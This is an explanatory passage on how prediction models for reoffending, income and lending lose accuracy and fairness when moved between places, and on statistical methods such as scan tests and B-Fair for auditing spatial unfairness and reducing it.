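Five of the nine types were standard machine learning methods. On this problem, their Kentucky-trained versions scored 3.5 to 6.0 points (one point is 0.01 of AUC) below the locally trained versions in Broward. In Kentucky, the Broward-trained versions scored 5.1 to 8.6 points below the local ones. The other four types were designed to be easy to interpret, and their Broward-trained versions lost 4.6 to 12.0 points in Kentucky. Out of every 100 pairs of one person who reoffends and one who doesn't, a model that loses 5 points puts about five more in the wrong order.

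In Broward, the local version had the higher AUC in 99 of 108 comparisons across all twelve problems and nine types of model. Most of the exceptions were single decision trees.

The loss looks much larger if the model's results in Broward are compared with its results at home. Kentucky's random forest had an AUC of 0.752 in Kentucky and 0.619 in Broward, a drop of 13 points. But Broward's own random forest reached only 0.657 there, so about 9 of those points reflect how much harder reoffending was to predict in Broward. Broward's random forest did better in Kentucky than at home, but worse than Kentucky's own. The change in a model's accuracy between places is therefore a poor measure of the accuracy lost by moving the model, unless there is a local model to compare it with.

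### Two short scoring tables

Age is one reason the models transferred badly. Reoffending was most common among people aged about 18 to 29 in Broward, but peaked in the early to mid-thirties in Kentucky. The points tables for any new charge within two years reflect this difference.

| | Broward table | Kentucky table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Aged 31 or under | At least 2 past arrests |
| 1 point | At least 4 past misdemeanour charges | At least 3 past arrests |
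| 1 point | A charge in the last three years | At least 5 past arrests |

Both tables convert the total score into the probability of a new charge with the formula 1/(1 + e^(2 − score)). A score of 0 means a 12% chance, 1 means 27%, 2 means 50% and 3 means 73%.

A 25-year-old whose only past arrest was last year gets 2 points and a 50% risk from the Broward table, but no points and a 12% risk from the Kentucky table. A 45-year-old with five felony arrests, the last of them ten years ago, gets a 12% risk from the Broward table and a 73% risk from the Kentucky one. Almost every Broward points table used age in some form, but none of Kentucky's did.

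### What sample size can explain

The Kentucky dataset was 128 times as large as Broward's, which could explain part of the loss in Kentucky. Only about 176 people in the Broward data had a new property charge within two years, and a model can easily fit chance patterns in so few cases. One linear method trained on the Broward data had an AUC of 0.556 for property charges in Kentucky, barely better than guessing, while the same method trained on Kentucky data reached 0.784. Researchers could separate the effect of sample size from that of place by training a model on 1,954 randomly chosen people from Kentucky, the number in the Broward data, and testing it on the rest.

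Sample size cannot explain the loss in Broward, because the imported models had far more training data than the local ones and still did worse. The loss of 3.5 to 6.0 points may understate the effect of moving a model, since more local data would probably have improved the Broward models.

The two datasets counted charges differently, which may account for some of the loss in both directions. The Kentucky data counted only charges that led to a conviction, while the Broward data counted all charges because restricting it to convictions would have left only 1,297 people. This difference may also help explain why 45.5% of people in Broward had a new charge within two years, compared with 20.4% in Kentucky.

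The AUC doesn't depend on such differences in base rates, so the experiment doesn't show how far off the predicted probabilities were. The error could be large. If only the base rate differed (pure label shift), a 20% risk in Kentucky would correspond to about 45% in Broward.

### Income predictions across US states

Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, built prediction tasks from a US census survey that covers every state. In the main task, a model predicts whether a worker earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained a model in one state, tested it in the 49 others, and measured its accuracy and the gap between racial groups in the share predicted to earn that much. Both could rise or fall from one state to another. When they adjusted a model to remove the racial gap in its home state, the gap could reappear in other states.

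A rise in accuracy can also be misleading. According to figures in the case study *Context matters for fairness* (Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi, 2022), only about 12% of workers in the Puerto Rico data earn over $50,000, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be right about 88% of the time. In the same study, the model trained on Puerto Rico's data appeared to treat racial groups fairly on one measure when used in other states, but only because it missed high earners in minority groups.

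Ding and colleagues also trained a model on national data from 2014 and tested it on each year up to 2018. Its accuracy fell slightly, but the racial gap in its predictions hardly changed. One likely reason is that this gap depends only on the model's inputs. If people's jobs, ages and hours stay much the same while wages rise, a fixed model will make much the same predictions, but more of them will be wrong.

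The state comparisons by Chen and colleagues fit this explanation. Between states, the inputs shifted most, especially race. Within states between 2014 and 2018, the share of people earning over $50,000 shifted at least ten times as much as any input. But Chen and colleagues also found that a model trained on one state's 2014 data could become less accurate and less fair between men and women by 2018. The stability that Ding and colleagues found in a national model may therefore not extend to every state or pair of groups. They also observed it over only four years, without a recession.

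More recent work confirms that models can make large errors when used in a different state. In *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026), a model trained in California without location inputs overestimated average income by 8.0% in Massachusetts, 14.0% in Texas, 23.2% in Oregon and 28.6% in Alabama. The experiment imitated a federal programme whose income estimates help decide how much money school districts receive, so such errors could make a poor state look less needy than it is.

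Statistical corrections help but don't always solve the problem. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) tested a method that uses one state's data to estimate results for another. The method improved on earlier ones, but its margins of error were still too narrow for several states, including California, New York and Tennessee.

A finding about a method can hold in several states even when a model trained in one of them does not work in the others. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) studied a fairness rule that relies on predicted incomes. Because the predictions contain errors, the rule removes only part of the real gap between two groups. About 34.4% of the gap remained in California and 35.7% in Texas, which is evidence that the rule behaves similarly in the two states. The researchers trained a new model for Texas, so the results do not show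 that California's model would work there.

### The Public Safety Assessment

The best evidence against a general loss comes from the Public Safety Assessment, which Kentucky adopted in 2013. The tool gives points for age, the current charge and criminal history, and predicts missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes before trial. Its developers used cases from about 300 US jurisdictions. The University of New Mexico's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* gives the number of cases as about 750,000, but Wang and colleagues give it as 1.5 million.

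Local studies of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) have generally found that people with higher scores do worse. DeMichele et al. (2020), in *Public safety assessment*, examined 164,597 Kentucky cases and judged the tool about as accurate as others in the field. They found that race affected how well it predicted missed court dates, though in their view not enough to cause disparate impact. In A2J Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025), which used arrests from 2016 to 2020, new offences rose by a similar amount with each step up the new-crime scale, apart from small departures in the middle.

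In the University of New Mexico's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*, about 92% of people in the lowest risk category for new crime had no new offense before trial, compared with about 60% in the highest. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for defendants' demographics and level of supervision. Predictions of violent crime were less accurate.

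These studies show that the tool can still separate higher-risk from lower-risk defendants in places with different courts and police. But they test only people whom judges released, and the same score can mean a different level of risk in two counties even if it ranks people correctly in both. A study of one county also doesn't show how much better a local model would have done. Researchers in Yolo County, California, warned that Ohio's pretrial tool, which more than 50 jurisdictions have adopted, may be less accurate outside Ohio because people, laws and supervision differ.

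Wang and colleagues compared the Public Safety Assessment with local models. The table uses their results for a new charge of any kind within two years.

| | Broward | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment | 0.605 | 0.711 |
| Models imported from the other place | 0.568–0.619 | 0.626–0.704 |
| Local models | 0.622–0.670 | 0.704–0.757 |

In Kentucky, the national tool did better than every model imported from Broward, but in Broward it did about as well as the models imported from Kentucky. The comparison is rough because the tool uses different inputs and its designers meant it to cover only the period before trial.

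Wang and colleagues conclude that even a statewide model improves on one that uses data from across the country. Most of their local models did beat the national tool, but many were also more complex. A points table that could use all of Kentucky's inputs had an AUC of 0.708, slightly below the national tool's 0.711. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from allowing a more complicated formula, not from local data alone. In Broward, the local points table's AUC was about 2 points higher than the national tool's, but the sample was so small that the difference could easily be chance.

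In Kentucky, some local models had smaller racial gaps in accuracy than the national tool. The national tool's AUC was 2.1 points lower for Black defendants than for white ones. The gap was 0.9 points for the best interpretable local model and 0.3 for the points table. The researchers tried the same analysis in Broward, but the groups there were too small for reliable results. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence about whether moving a model between the two places makes it less fair.

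### Missing tests in lending and hiring

Comparable public tests on loan repayments are hard to find. A useful test would train a credit model on borrowers in several countries, test it in one that was left out, and repeat this for each country. *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (2026) used this design for childhood anaemia. The models consistently did slightly worse in countries missing from the training data, where their AUCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.69. They did best in Guatemala and worst in Ghana and Liberia. A lender entering a new market would want to know about this variation, which an average drop in accuracy would hide.

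The closest credit study covers four countries but does not test a model trained in one country on another. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) trained and tested one model on survey data from 23,524 people in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, with country as an input. The model predicted whether each person had a bank account, as a stand-in for whether a digital lender would consider them. Its overall AUC was 0.869, but it predicted an account for Rwandans only 19% as often as for Kenyans, for Ugandans 22% as often and for Tanzanians 29% as often.

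Those gaps largely reflect real differences in access to banks. They may also partly reflect timing, since the surveys took place at different times between 2016 and 2018. Researchers could use the same data to train a model on three of the countries and test it on the fourth, but they would still be testing predictions of account ownership, and many people without an account might repay a loan if they could get one. Kanziga and colleagues used account ownership partly because they knew of no public African data on loan defaults with equally good information about gender, education and where people live.

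There appear to be no public tests of how well a hiring model trained on recruits in one region predicts in another. One task in the census data is to predict whether someone has a job, but an employer needs to predict how an applicant would perform in a particular job. To test such predictions across regions, researchers would need several employers to share records and measure performance in the same way.

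### One national model or many local ones

Ding and colleagues compared one income model for the whole United States with separate state models, each used only in its own state. They measured the racial gap as the share of white people predicted to earn over $50,000 minus the same share for Black people.

| | Accuracy | Gap between white and Black people |
|---|---|---|
| One national model | 81.7% | 17.7 points |
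| Separate state models | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| National model, adjusted for statistical parity | 79.2% | 0.3 points |
| State models, adjusted for statistical parity | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

The state models were about one percentage point more accurate, and their racial gap was slightly smaller. Adjusting for parity reduced the gap far more than switching to state models did, but it lowered accuracy by more than two points. The adjusted state models slightly favoured Black people nationwide, even though the adjustment aimed for equal rates within each state. This can happen because Black and white Americans are spread differently across the states.

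Ghodsi and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion because they asked a different question. They used each state's model in other states and compared it with a national model trained without the state being tested. The national model usually had smaller racial gaps in error rates, even after they applied two methods for reducing unfairness. Together, the two studies suggest that a state's own model is the best choice for that state, but that a national model is safer than another state's model when the state has no data. However, Ghodsi and colleagues tested only one simple type of model and looked only at race.

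They also suggest that a model will be fairer in a state that resembles its training data, but similar inputs don't guarantee a fair result, as some of their own figures show. They added the racial gaps in the two kinds of error, so zero means equal error rates. The total was 0.35 in North Carolina, the state most similar to the others, and 0.30 in Massachusetts, the least similar. It was only 0.17 in Idaho, which was in the middle.

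Whether local data are worth using depends on how much places differ and how many records each one has. Suppose a county's true default rate is 20% and a lender has records for n local borrowers. The standard error of the local estimate, its typical error due to chance, is √(0.2 × 0.8/n). If the national rate differs from the county's by 5 points, the local estimate becomes more reliable than the national rate once the lender has more than 64 borrowers. The lender needs more than 400 borrowers if the difference is 2 points, and more than 1,600 if it is 1 point. A model with many inputs has to estimate many such quantities, so it needs much more data.

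The problem is worse for small groups. If a group makes up 5% of borrowers, the lender needs 8,000 local records to have 400 from that group. The census data that Ghodsi and colleagues used include 197,193 workers in California but only 5,547 in Montana, of whom 20 are Black. With a true rate of 20%, an estimate from 20 people has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. A model trained on Montana's data may fit the state well on average but give a lender almost no reliable information about its Black residents.

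More data doesn't necessarily reduce gaps between groups. Ding and colleagues compared a model trained on about 50,000 people surveyed in 1994 with one trained on data from 1.6 million people in 2018. The older model correctly identified 58.0% of white high earners and 46.5% of Black high earners, a gap of 11.5 points. The newer model's gap was 14.8 points. The comparison shows that a large national dataset can leave a substantial gap, but not that more data made the model less fair, because the surveys differed and the $50,000 threshold for high earners was worth much less by 2018.

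The same tradeoff applies within a state. The Kentucky data that Wang and colleagues used covers an average of about 2,090 people in each of the state's 120 counties. That is slightly more than Broward had, and Broward's models predicted new charges of any kind better than models trained on all of Kentucky. But only 3.4% of people in the Kentucky data had a new conviction for a violent offence within two years, or about 71 people in an average county. A county might therefore have enough data to build its own model for reoffending in general but still have to rely on the state's model for violent crime.

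## How can an auditor test whether a system is unfair to a place?

An auditor who knows where each applicant lives can compare approval rates between areas. This is harder than comparing men with women, because someone has to decide where to draw the boundaries. Neighbours also tend to get similar decisions even from a fair lender, which makes chance differences between areas larger than standard tests assume. If a difference is real, the auditor still has to find out whether there is a good reason for it.

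### Boundaries and neighbours

The table shows how many applicants a lender approves in an invented city of eight districts, with 100 applicants in each.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| South | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |

An auditor who compares the northern and southern halves of the city finds that the lender approves 60% of applicants in each. The western and eastern halves also have equal rates. But the city's four columns of districts have rates of 80%, 40%, 80% and 40%. The auditor could also split the city into two L-shaped zones of equal size. The zone made up of column 1 and the northern districts of columns 2 and 3 has a rate of 70%, and the rest of the city has a rate of 50%.

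This is the modifiable areal unit problem, in which statistics for areas change with the areas' size or boundaries. Geographers, who have known about the problem since 1934, call the effect of size the scale effect and the effect of boundaries the zonal effect. Political parties exploit the problem when they gerrymander electoral districts, and a lender that could choose the boundaries for its own audit could pick ones that make its system look fair. Saxena and colleagues warn that a system may look fair by census tract and unfair by zip code. They recommend that auditors repeat their tests with several plausible sets of boundaries and report how much the results vary.

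Another problem is spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby things to resemble each other. Neighbours often have similar jobs, incomes and homes, so their applications tend to succeed or fail together. Standard statistical tests assume that each decision is independent of the others, so they overstate how much information the data contain.

Suppose a lender approves 60% of 400 applicants in one district and 52% of 400 in another. If the decisions were independent, an 8-point gap or larger would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, and most auditors would call it significant. But suppose the applicants live in clusters of 20, and the decisions within each cluster have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of each district's approval rate is then 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large, so 400 applicants provide about as much information as 138 independent ones. A gap this large would then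 arise by chance about 18% of the time.

### Averaging over many grids

Xie, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness by “Where”*, tried to make the result depend less on any one set of boundaries. They covered the map with rectangular grids that had different numbers of rows and columns. For each grid, they calculated the variance in a model's performance between cells, then averaged the variances across all the grids. A lower average means a fairer model.

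The same calculation works for approval rates. In the invented city, the variance is zero for the three grids that use halves or quarters. It is 0.04 for the two grids that use four columns or eight districts, because every cell's rate is 20 percentage points from the average and 0.2² = 0.04. The average variance over all five grids is 0.016, so it reveals the unfairness even though three of the grids show none. Xie and colleagues tested their measure on a model that identifies crops in satellite images of California, where they could spread the data evenly over the map, but loan applicants are distributed unevenly.

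Approval rates vary by chance, especially in cells with few applicants. If every applicant has a 50% chance of approval, the variance of a cell's approval rate is 0.25 divided by the number of applicants. That is 0.0025 for a cell with 100 applicants and 0.25 for a cell with one.

Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Spatial Fairness*, showed that this can make an unfair system look fairer than a fair one. They placed 10,000 decisions at real mortgage locations in Florida and made each one favourable with 50% probability, so the system was fair by design. They then spread another 10,000 decisions evenly over a rectangle and made two-thirds favourable in the left half and one-third in the right. The fair system scored 0.0522 and the unfair one 0.0431, where a lower score is supposed to mean a fairer system.

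About 0.028 of the unfair system's score comes from the gap between the two halves of the rectangle, and the rest comes from chance. The fair system's score comes entirely from chance, and is about what we would expect if each cell held five applicants. An auditor could not choose a cutoff that passes the fair system and fails the unfair one.

The measure is also poor at locating problems. When Sacharidis and colleagues applied it to Bank of America's mortgage decisions, the 50 most suspicious cells all contained very few applicants, and the bank had refused all of them. The largest cell, in Iowa, had five applicants.

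### The scan test

Sacharidis and colleagues propose a different test, adapted from a method for finding disease clusters. Its null hypothesis is that everyone has the same chance of approval wherever they live. The alternative is that the chance of approval in some region differs from the chance everywhere else.

The test measures how well each explanation fits by its likelihood, the probability it gives to the decisions that the lender actually made. Suppose there are N applicants, of whom P are approved, and a region R contains n of the applicants and p of the approvals. With a single approval rate ρ = P/N, the logarithm of the likelihood is:

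ln L₀ = P ln ρ + (N − P) ln(1 − ρ)

With separate rates inside the region (a = p/n) and outside it (b = (P − p)/(N − n)), it is:

ln L₁ = p ln a + (n − p) ln(1 − a) + (P − p) ln b + (N − n − P + p) ln(1 − b)

The gain, ln L₁ − ln L₀, measures how much better two rates fit the data than one does. The table compares two possible regions for a lender that approves 600 of 1,000 applicants.

| | Region with 40 of 100 approved | Region with 0 of 5 approved |
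|---|---|---|
| Approval rate inside | 40% | 0% |
| Approval rate outside | 62.2% | 60.3% |
| ln L₀ (one rate) | −673.0 | −673.0 |
| ln L₁ (two rates) | −664.0 | −668.4 |
| Gain | 9.0 | 4.6 |

A region where all five applicants were refused has a more extreme refusal rate than one where 60 of 100 were refused, but it is weaker evidence of unfairness. If the lender refuses 40% of applicants everywhere, all five applicants in a region will be refused about 1% of the time, so an auditor who examines hundreds of such regions should expect to find several. In a region of 100 applicants, 60 or more refusals would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

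The gain can never be negative, because two rates always fit the data at least as well as one. An auditor who searches thousands of regions for the largest gain will therefore find a fairly large one even if the lender is fair. To see how large a gain can arise by chance, the auditor simulates fair lenders. In each simulation, the auditor keeps every applicant's location the same, approves each applicant with probability ρ, and records the largest gain in any region.

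If the auditor runs 999 simulations and two produce a larger gain than the real data, the real result ranks third out of 1,000 and the p-value is 0.003. A small p-value is evidence against fairness. Because each simulation searches the same regions as the real audit, the p-value accounts for the number of regions searched.

The scan test classified both artificial datasets correctly. It reduces the boundary problem because an auditor can scan overlapping regions of many sizes, but it can still miss an unfair region that matches none of the shapes scanned. Lettich and colleagues point out that Sacharidis and colleagues did not measure how often the test detects unfairness or how accurately it locates that unfairness, and gave no rule for choosing region sizes.

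### Bank of America and Los Angeles

Sacharidis and colleagues applied the scan test to Bank of America's public mortgage records for 2021, which contained 206,418 decisions, 62% of them approvals. They divided the United States into a grid of 100 by 50 cells and found 59 cells where the approval rate differed significantly from that in the rest of the country. The strongest evidence came from a cell in northern California that the bank appeared to favour, where it had approved 84% of almost 8,000 applications.

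They then scanned 2,000 overlapping squares, with sides of roughly 10 to 200 kilometres. They found 700 significant squares and reduced these to 28 that did not overlap. One of the smallest was near Tampa, Florida, and had 473 applications. A much larger one centred on nearby Orlando had 4,783.

In the grid analysis, a gain had to exceed 9.6 to count as significant. In a cell with 8,000 applications, a gap of less than 2.5 percentage points from the average approval rate would be enough to pass this cutoff. A sparsely populated cell where the bank refused everyone would need about ten applicants to pass. The test can therefore flag trivial differences in big cities and miss severe ones in small rural places. An auditor should report the size of each gap alongside its p-value.

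The scan test can also check equal opportunity if the auditor knows the correct decisions. Sacharidis and colleagues trained their own model on Los Angeles crime records from 2010 to 2019 to predict whether an incident was serious. The model correctly identified 58% of the 61,266 serious crimes they tested it on, but the rate differed significantly in five cells of a 20 by 20 grid. In one cell, in Hollywood, it identified only 51% of almost 3,000 serious crimes. If the police had used such a model to set priorities, it would have given too little weight to serious crimes there.

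### What the scan test leaves out

The mortgage analysis did not adjust for applicants' finances. If applicants in northern California had higher incomes or better credit than applicants elsewhere, a lender that applied one rule everywhere would approve a larger share of them. Sacharidis and colleagues present the flagged regions as places to investigate further. Checking equal opportunity instead, as in the Los Angeles analysis, would help, but a lender doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid.

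The simulations also assume that a fair lender's decisions are independent of each other. If a factory closes and many people in one town lose their jobs, a fair lender will refuse many of them, and the test will flag the town. Jafta and colleagues object that in such cases the test measures how strongly outcomes cluster for legitimate reasons.

US law does not forbid decisions based on location alone, so an auditor who flags a region still has to show that the pattern harms a protected group. The scan can also miss illegal discrimination. If a lender approved 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants in every district, and every district had the same racial mix, the overall approval rate would be the same in each district and the scan would find nothing.

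The *Legally-Compliant Spatial Fairness Framework* (Saxena, Mathur and Shahabi, 2025) addresses the objections about merit and the law by including other information about applicants in the scan. According to Lettich and colleagues, the method looks for pairs of areas whose residents are similar in permitted characteristics, such as income, but differ in a protected one, such as race. It then uses a modified scan test to find pairs with substantially different outcomes. For example, an auditor might compare two districts with similar incomes and debts, one mostly Black and one mostly white. If the lender approves 45% of applicants in one and 62% in the other, the gap is harder to defend than the same gap between a rich district and a poor one.

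Someone has to decide which characteristics matter and how similar two areas must be, which may take detailed knowledge of lending. Lettich and colleagues also warn that redrawn boundaries can still hide unfairness by merging an affected area with fairly treated neighbours. Two districts can have the same average income but very different applicants. If everyone in one district earns $60,000, while half the people in the other earn $20,000 and half earn $100,000, a fair lender might approve a different share of applicants in each.

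### Auditing the places people visit

All these tests assign each person to one location. But a model can also penalise people for the combination of places they visit, and Lettich and colleagues extend the scan test to such combinations.

The method first finds the places where each person stops for at least ten minutes. It then covers the map with 40 overlapping grids, with cells from 50 metres to 1 kilometre wide. For each person, it keeps the eight cells on each grid that they visit on the most days. For every combination of cells that at least one person visits, it compares the model's decisions about the people who share that combination with those about everyone else. To see how large a difference chance could produce, it randomly shuffles the decisions 999 times.

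Lettich and colleagues had no suitable real data, so they simulated ten days of movement by 100,000 people in Atlanta. They gave a group of about 400 people who shared certain places a different rate of favourable decisions from everyone else, and repeated this 1,000 times for each size of difference.

| Gap in favourable decisions | Audits that detected it | Share of the affected group identified | Share of flagged people who were in the group |
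|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 45.1% | 67.1% | 59.5% |
| 30 points | 94.2% | 81.6% | 35.2% |
| 40 points | 99.8% | 92.6% | 19.3% |
| 60 points | 100% | 99.3% | 6.5% |

The last two columns cover only the audits that detected the gap. A large gap is easy to detect but hard to trace to the exact group affected, because the audit also flags nearby combinations that include some of the same people. When the gap is 40 points, the audit flags nearly everyone in the affected group, but four out of five people it flags are outside that group. The audit would miss a 20-point gap, like the one in the first section's loan example, more than half the time.

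Large cells were generally better for detecting unfairness and small ones for locating it. Lettich and colleagues therefore suggest that auditors look for evidence across all the grids, use the large cells to find the general area, and use smaller cells to narrow it down. Their method requires only equal rates of favourable decisions, so the objection about merit applies to it too.

### How B-Fair compares people

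Jafta and colleagues' B-Fair method compares similar individuals instead of whole areas. It adjusts each person's recorded features for location and estimates a smooth map of the probability that a resident of each place belongs to the protected group. The map avoids fixed boundaries, but the auditor still has to choose how smooth it should be.

The method then links people whose adjusted features are similar and gives each pair a weight w, which is larger for closer matches. A pair counts against the system only if one person gets the worse decision and lives where the protected group's share is higher. The score is:

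T = Σ w |π₁ − π₂| Δ / Σ w

Here π₁ and π₂ are the protected group's estimated shares where the two people live, and Δ is 1 if the pair counts against the system and 0 otherwise.

For example, an auditor might have three pairs of applicants, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. In the first pair, the lender refuses someone from an area where the share is 80% and approves a similar person from an area where it is 20%. This adds 0.6 to the top of the formula. In the other two pairs, the lender either treats both people alike or refuses the one from the area with the lower share, which adds nothing. The score is 0.6 divided by the total weight of 2, or 0.3.

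Even a fair lender scores above zero. If two similar people each have a 30% chance of refusal, there is a 21% chance (0.3 × 0.7) that the lender refuses only the one from the area with the higher share. The auditor therefore has to compare the lender's score with the score a fair system would get in the same city.

### The six-step protocol

In a second paper, Jafta and colleagues set out how to conduct an audit with B-Fair or a similar measure.

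1. The regulator, with experts and affected people, declares which features make applicants comparable.
2. The regulator declares how much outcomes may vary between regions in a fair system.
3. The auditor estimates the map of the protected group and adjusts the features for location, without using the decisions under audit.
4. The auditor calculates the disparity and its uncertainty.
5. The auditor simulates fair decisions in the same population and checks whether the real disparity is unusually large.
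6. The auditor reports the result together with the declarations behind it.

The regulator has to make the first two declarations before anyone examines the decisions, so that no one can tailor the declarations to produce a particular verdict. To test the protocol, Jafta and colleagues simulated cities of 800 people, some with fair decisions and some with unfair ones, and counted the protocol's errors. The intended rate of false alarms was 5%.

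The declaration in step 2 made a large difference. In some of the fair cities, outcomes clustered for reasons unrelated to the protected group. An audit that ignored this clustering flagged 15.9% of these cities as unfair, while one that used the true pattern of fair outcomes, which no real auditor could know, flagged 5.3%. The false alarms arose because legitimate clusters sometimes overlap with the protected group's neighbourhoods by chance. In further simulations, collecting more data made false alarms more common when the audit ignored clustering, raising the rate from 11.0% with 400 people to 21.4% with 1,600.

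A regulator can allow for legitimate clustering by letting fair outcomes vary smoothly across the map. A grid of points controls how detailed that variation may be. With two points per side, outcomes can change only gradually across the whole city, while six points allow patterns that are much more local. The table gives results for audits in which the auditor knew the true map of the protected group.

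| Points per side | Fair cities flagged | Unfair cities detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.4% | 55.0% |
| 3 | 4.4% | 46.6% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 30.0% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 14.6% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 11.0% |

Allowing more local variation generally reduces false alarms but makes the audit miss more unfair cities. Jafta and colleagues used three points per side and recommend that auditors also report the verdicts using a slightly coarser and a slightly finer setting.

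### Why each city needs its own threshold

If a regulator publishes one maximum score for every city, that threshold can cause many false alarms in populations other than the one it came from. In these simulations, the threshold came from fair cities without clustering. In fair cities with clustering, its false alarm rate was 21.0% when the audit used the true map and features, and 9.2% when it used estimates, as a real audit would have to. Calibrating each audit on its own city cut these rates to 6.2% and 3.4%.

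Clustering hardly changed the average score of the simulated fair cities, but it made scores vary much more between them.

| | City A (fair) | City B (unfair) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.0468 | 0.0405 |
| Borrowed threshold | 0.0441 | 0.0441 |
| Verdict with borrowed threshold | Unfair | Not flagged |
| City's own threshold | 0.0508 | 0.0396 |
| Verdict with own threshold | Not flagged | Unfair |

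The borrowed threshold wrongly flags City A as unfair and wrongly clears City B. City A's score is higher, but a fair system there would often score about as high. A fair system in City B would rarely reach City B's score.

### What a clean audit is worth

The realistic version of the audit detected only 22.4% of unfair systems when each city had its own threshold. With the borrowed threshold, it detected 27.4% but also raised more false alarms. The unfairness in these systems was substantial, roughly enough to raise someone's chance of a bad outcome from 30% in an area where the protected group's share is 20% to 48% in an area where it is 80%.

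Much of the audit's weakness comes from having to estimate where the protected group lives. The estimated map smooths out differences between neighbourhoods, which makes the measured disparity smaller. An audit using the group's true locations and the true features would have detected 43.8% of the unfair systems. More accurate location data could therefore make audits considerably more sensitive.

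Suppose half of all systems are unfair, and the audit flags 22.4% of the unfair ones and 3.4% of the fair ones. A flagged system then has an 87% chance of being unfair, while one that passes still has a 45% chance, only slightly below the original 50%. A regulator could reasonably investigate a lender because it failed the audit, but shouldn't accept a pass as proof of fairness.

Jafta and colleagues also applied B-Fair to ProPublica's data on car insurance in Chicago. Premiums and minority population were both strongly clustered geographically (Moran's I above 0.40). A single estimate of the disparity fell just short of the significance threshold (p = 0.068), but all 500 estimates that allowed for uncertainty in the map exceeded it. The estimated gap was about 11 to 12% of the median premium, similar to ProPublica's finding.

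This evidence is weaker than it looks because the data are average prices for zip codes, so the method compared areas rather than individual drivers. The threshold also came from randomly reshuffling the data, which breaks up legitimate clusters along with unfair ones. In the simulations, ignoring legitimate clustering caused many false alarms. A better test would apply the full six-step protocol to the prices individual drivers pay.

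B-Fair also leaves out some kinds of unfairness by design. It does not detect a lender that treats people of different races differently on the same street. It also misses penalties on places where no protected group is concentrated, so a lender could mark down every rural address, as the Finnish company did, and still pass. To find such a penalty, an auditor needs a test of location itself, such as the scan test, and then a check on whether applicants' finances explain the result.

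## What can be done to make models fairer across places?

Deleting addresses often leaves much of the gap between groups, because other inputs reveal where people live. Other remedies keep location in the model but limit its effect, change how the model learns, or adjust the model for each new place. Researchers have tested few of them on decisions about people.

### Smoothing a cutoff

Suppose a shop sends a discount to everyone within 5 kilometres, and its furthest customer lives 10 kilometres away. A customer at 4.9 kilometres gets the discount and one at 5.1 doesn't. Shaham and Ghinita replace such cutoffs with a smooth curve. They rescale distances so that the furthest customer is at 1, and require the chances P(x) and P(y) of any two customers, at distances x and y, to satisfy:

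|P(x) − P(y)| ≤ c·|x − y|

With c = 1, the chances of the two customers near the cutoff may differ by at most 2 percentage points. The shop could comply by giving each customer a chance of 1 − x, which is 51% for one and 49% for the other.

The curve is a polynomial, a₀ + a₁x + … + aₙxⁿ. Between 0 and 1, xⁱ never changes more than i times as fast as x, so the curve is fair whenever |a₁| + 2|a₂| + … + n|aₙ| ≤ c. A program only has to restrict these few coefficients while fitting the curve to the original scores, instead of comparing every pair of customers, which would take about 50 million comparisons for 10,000 customers.

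In a test on New York taxi trips, a model estimated whether each fare was reasonable. Its scores at first broke the rule (with c = 1) for 32% of pairs of trips, and the strictest curve removed every violation. In a second test, which allocated police budgets across Chicago by predicted crime, 44% of pairs of map cells broke the rule at first, and some curves cut this below 30%.

However, a smoother curve follows the original scores less closely. A larger c keeps the curve closer to them, and many of the tests used values from 25 to 100. But at 100, the shop's offers could go from certain to impossible within 100 metres, which is hardly different from a cutoff.

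The curve also uses only location. Two loan applicants on the same street would get the same score whatever their incomes, so a lender could sensibly smooth only the part of a score that comes from the address. The rule also protects people only from being treated very differently from their neighbours, so a poor district at the far edge of the shop's area would still get almost no discounts.

### The case for a clear boundary

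Saxena and colleagues object to blurred school catchments because low-income families need a clear line to plan around. Rich families can still buy a house in the middle of the catchment or pay for a private school, while poorer families can't tell what an address near a blurred edge is worth. Research on public benefits supports this concern by showing that complicated rules stop many eligible families from claiming them.

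This objection seems to have no published reply, but a school authority could publish the curve so that parents could look up the chance at any address. A family that stretches its budget for a 60% chance of a place would still have a 40% chance of paying the higher rent for nothing. However, a sharp boundary concentrates the price premium on the houses just inside it, so the family may not be able to afford those anyway. The objection is weaker for loans, because lenders don't usually publish their scoring rules and few families could plan a move around them.

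### Redrawing the areas

A model can be well calibrated for a whole city but badly calibrated in most of its neighbourhoods. Shaham and colleagues try to fix this by redrawing the neighbourhoods. Their algorithm trains a model, cuts the map in two, and keeps cutting each part in two. It places each cut so that the total prediction error is as equal as possible on both sides. Finally, it retrains the model with the new areas as an input.

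For example, four districts in a row might have 100 borrowers each. The model predicts 10 too few repayments in the first district, 4 too many in the second, 8 too few in the third and 2 too many in the fourth.

| Cut | Net error on the left | Net error on the right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After district 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| After district 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| After district 3 | 14 | 2 | 12 |

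The algorithm cuts after district 2. Each new area then has a net error of 6 repayments among 200 borrowers, or 3 percentage points. The average error across the original districts is 6 points. Redrawing the map halves the measured error without changing anyone's score, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Shaham and colleagues prove that, for a given model, dividing areas further can never lower this measure, so treating the whole city as one area always gives the lowest value.

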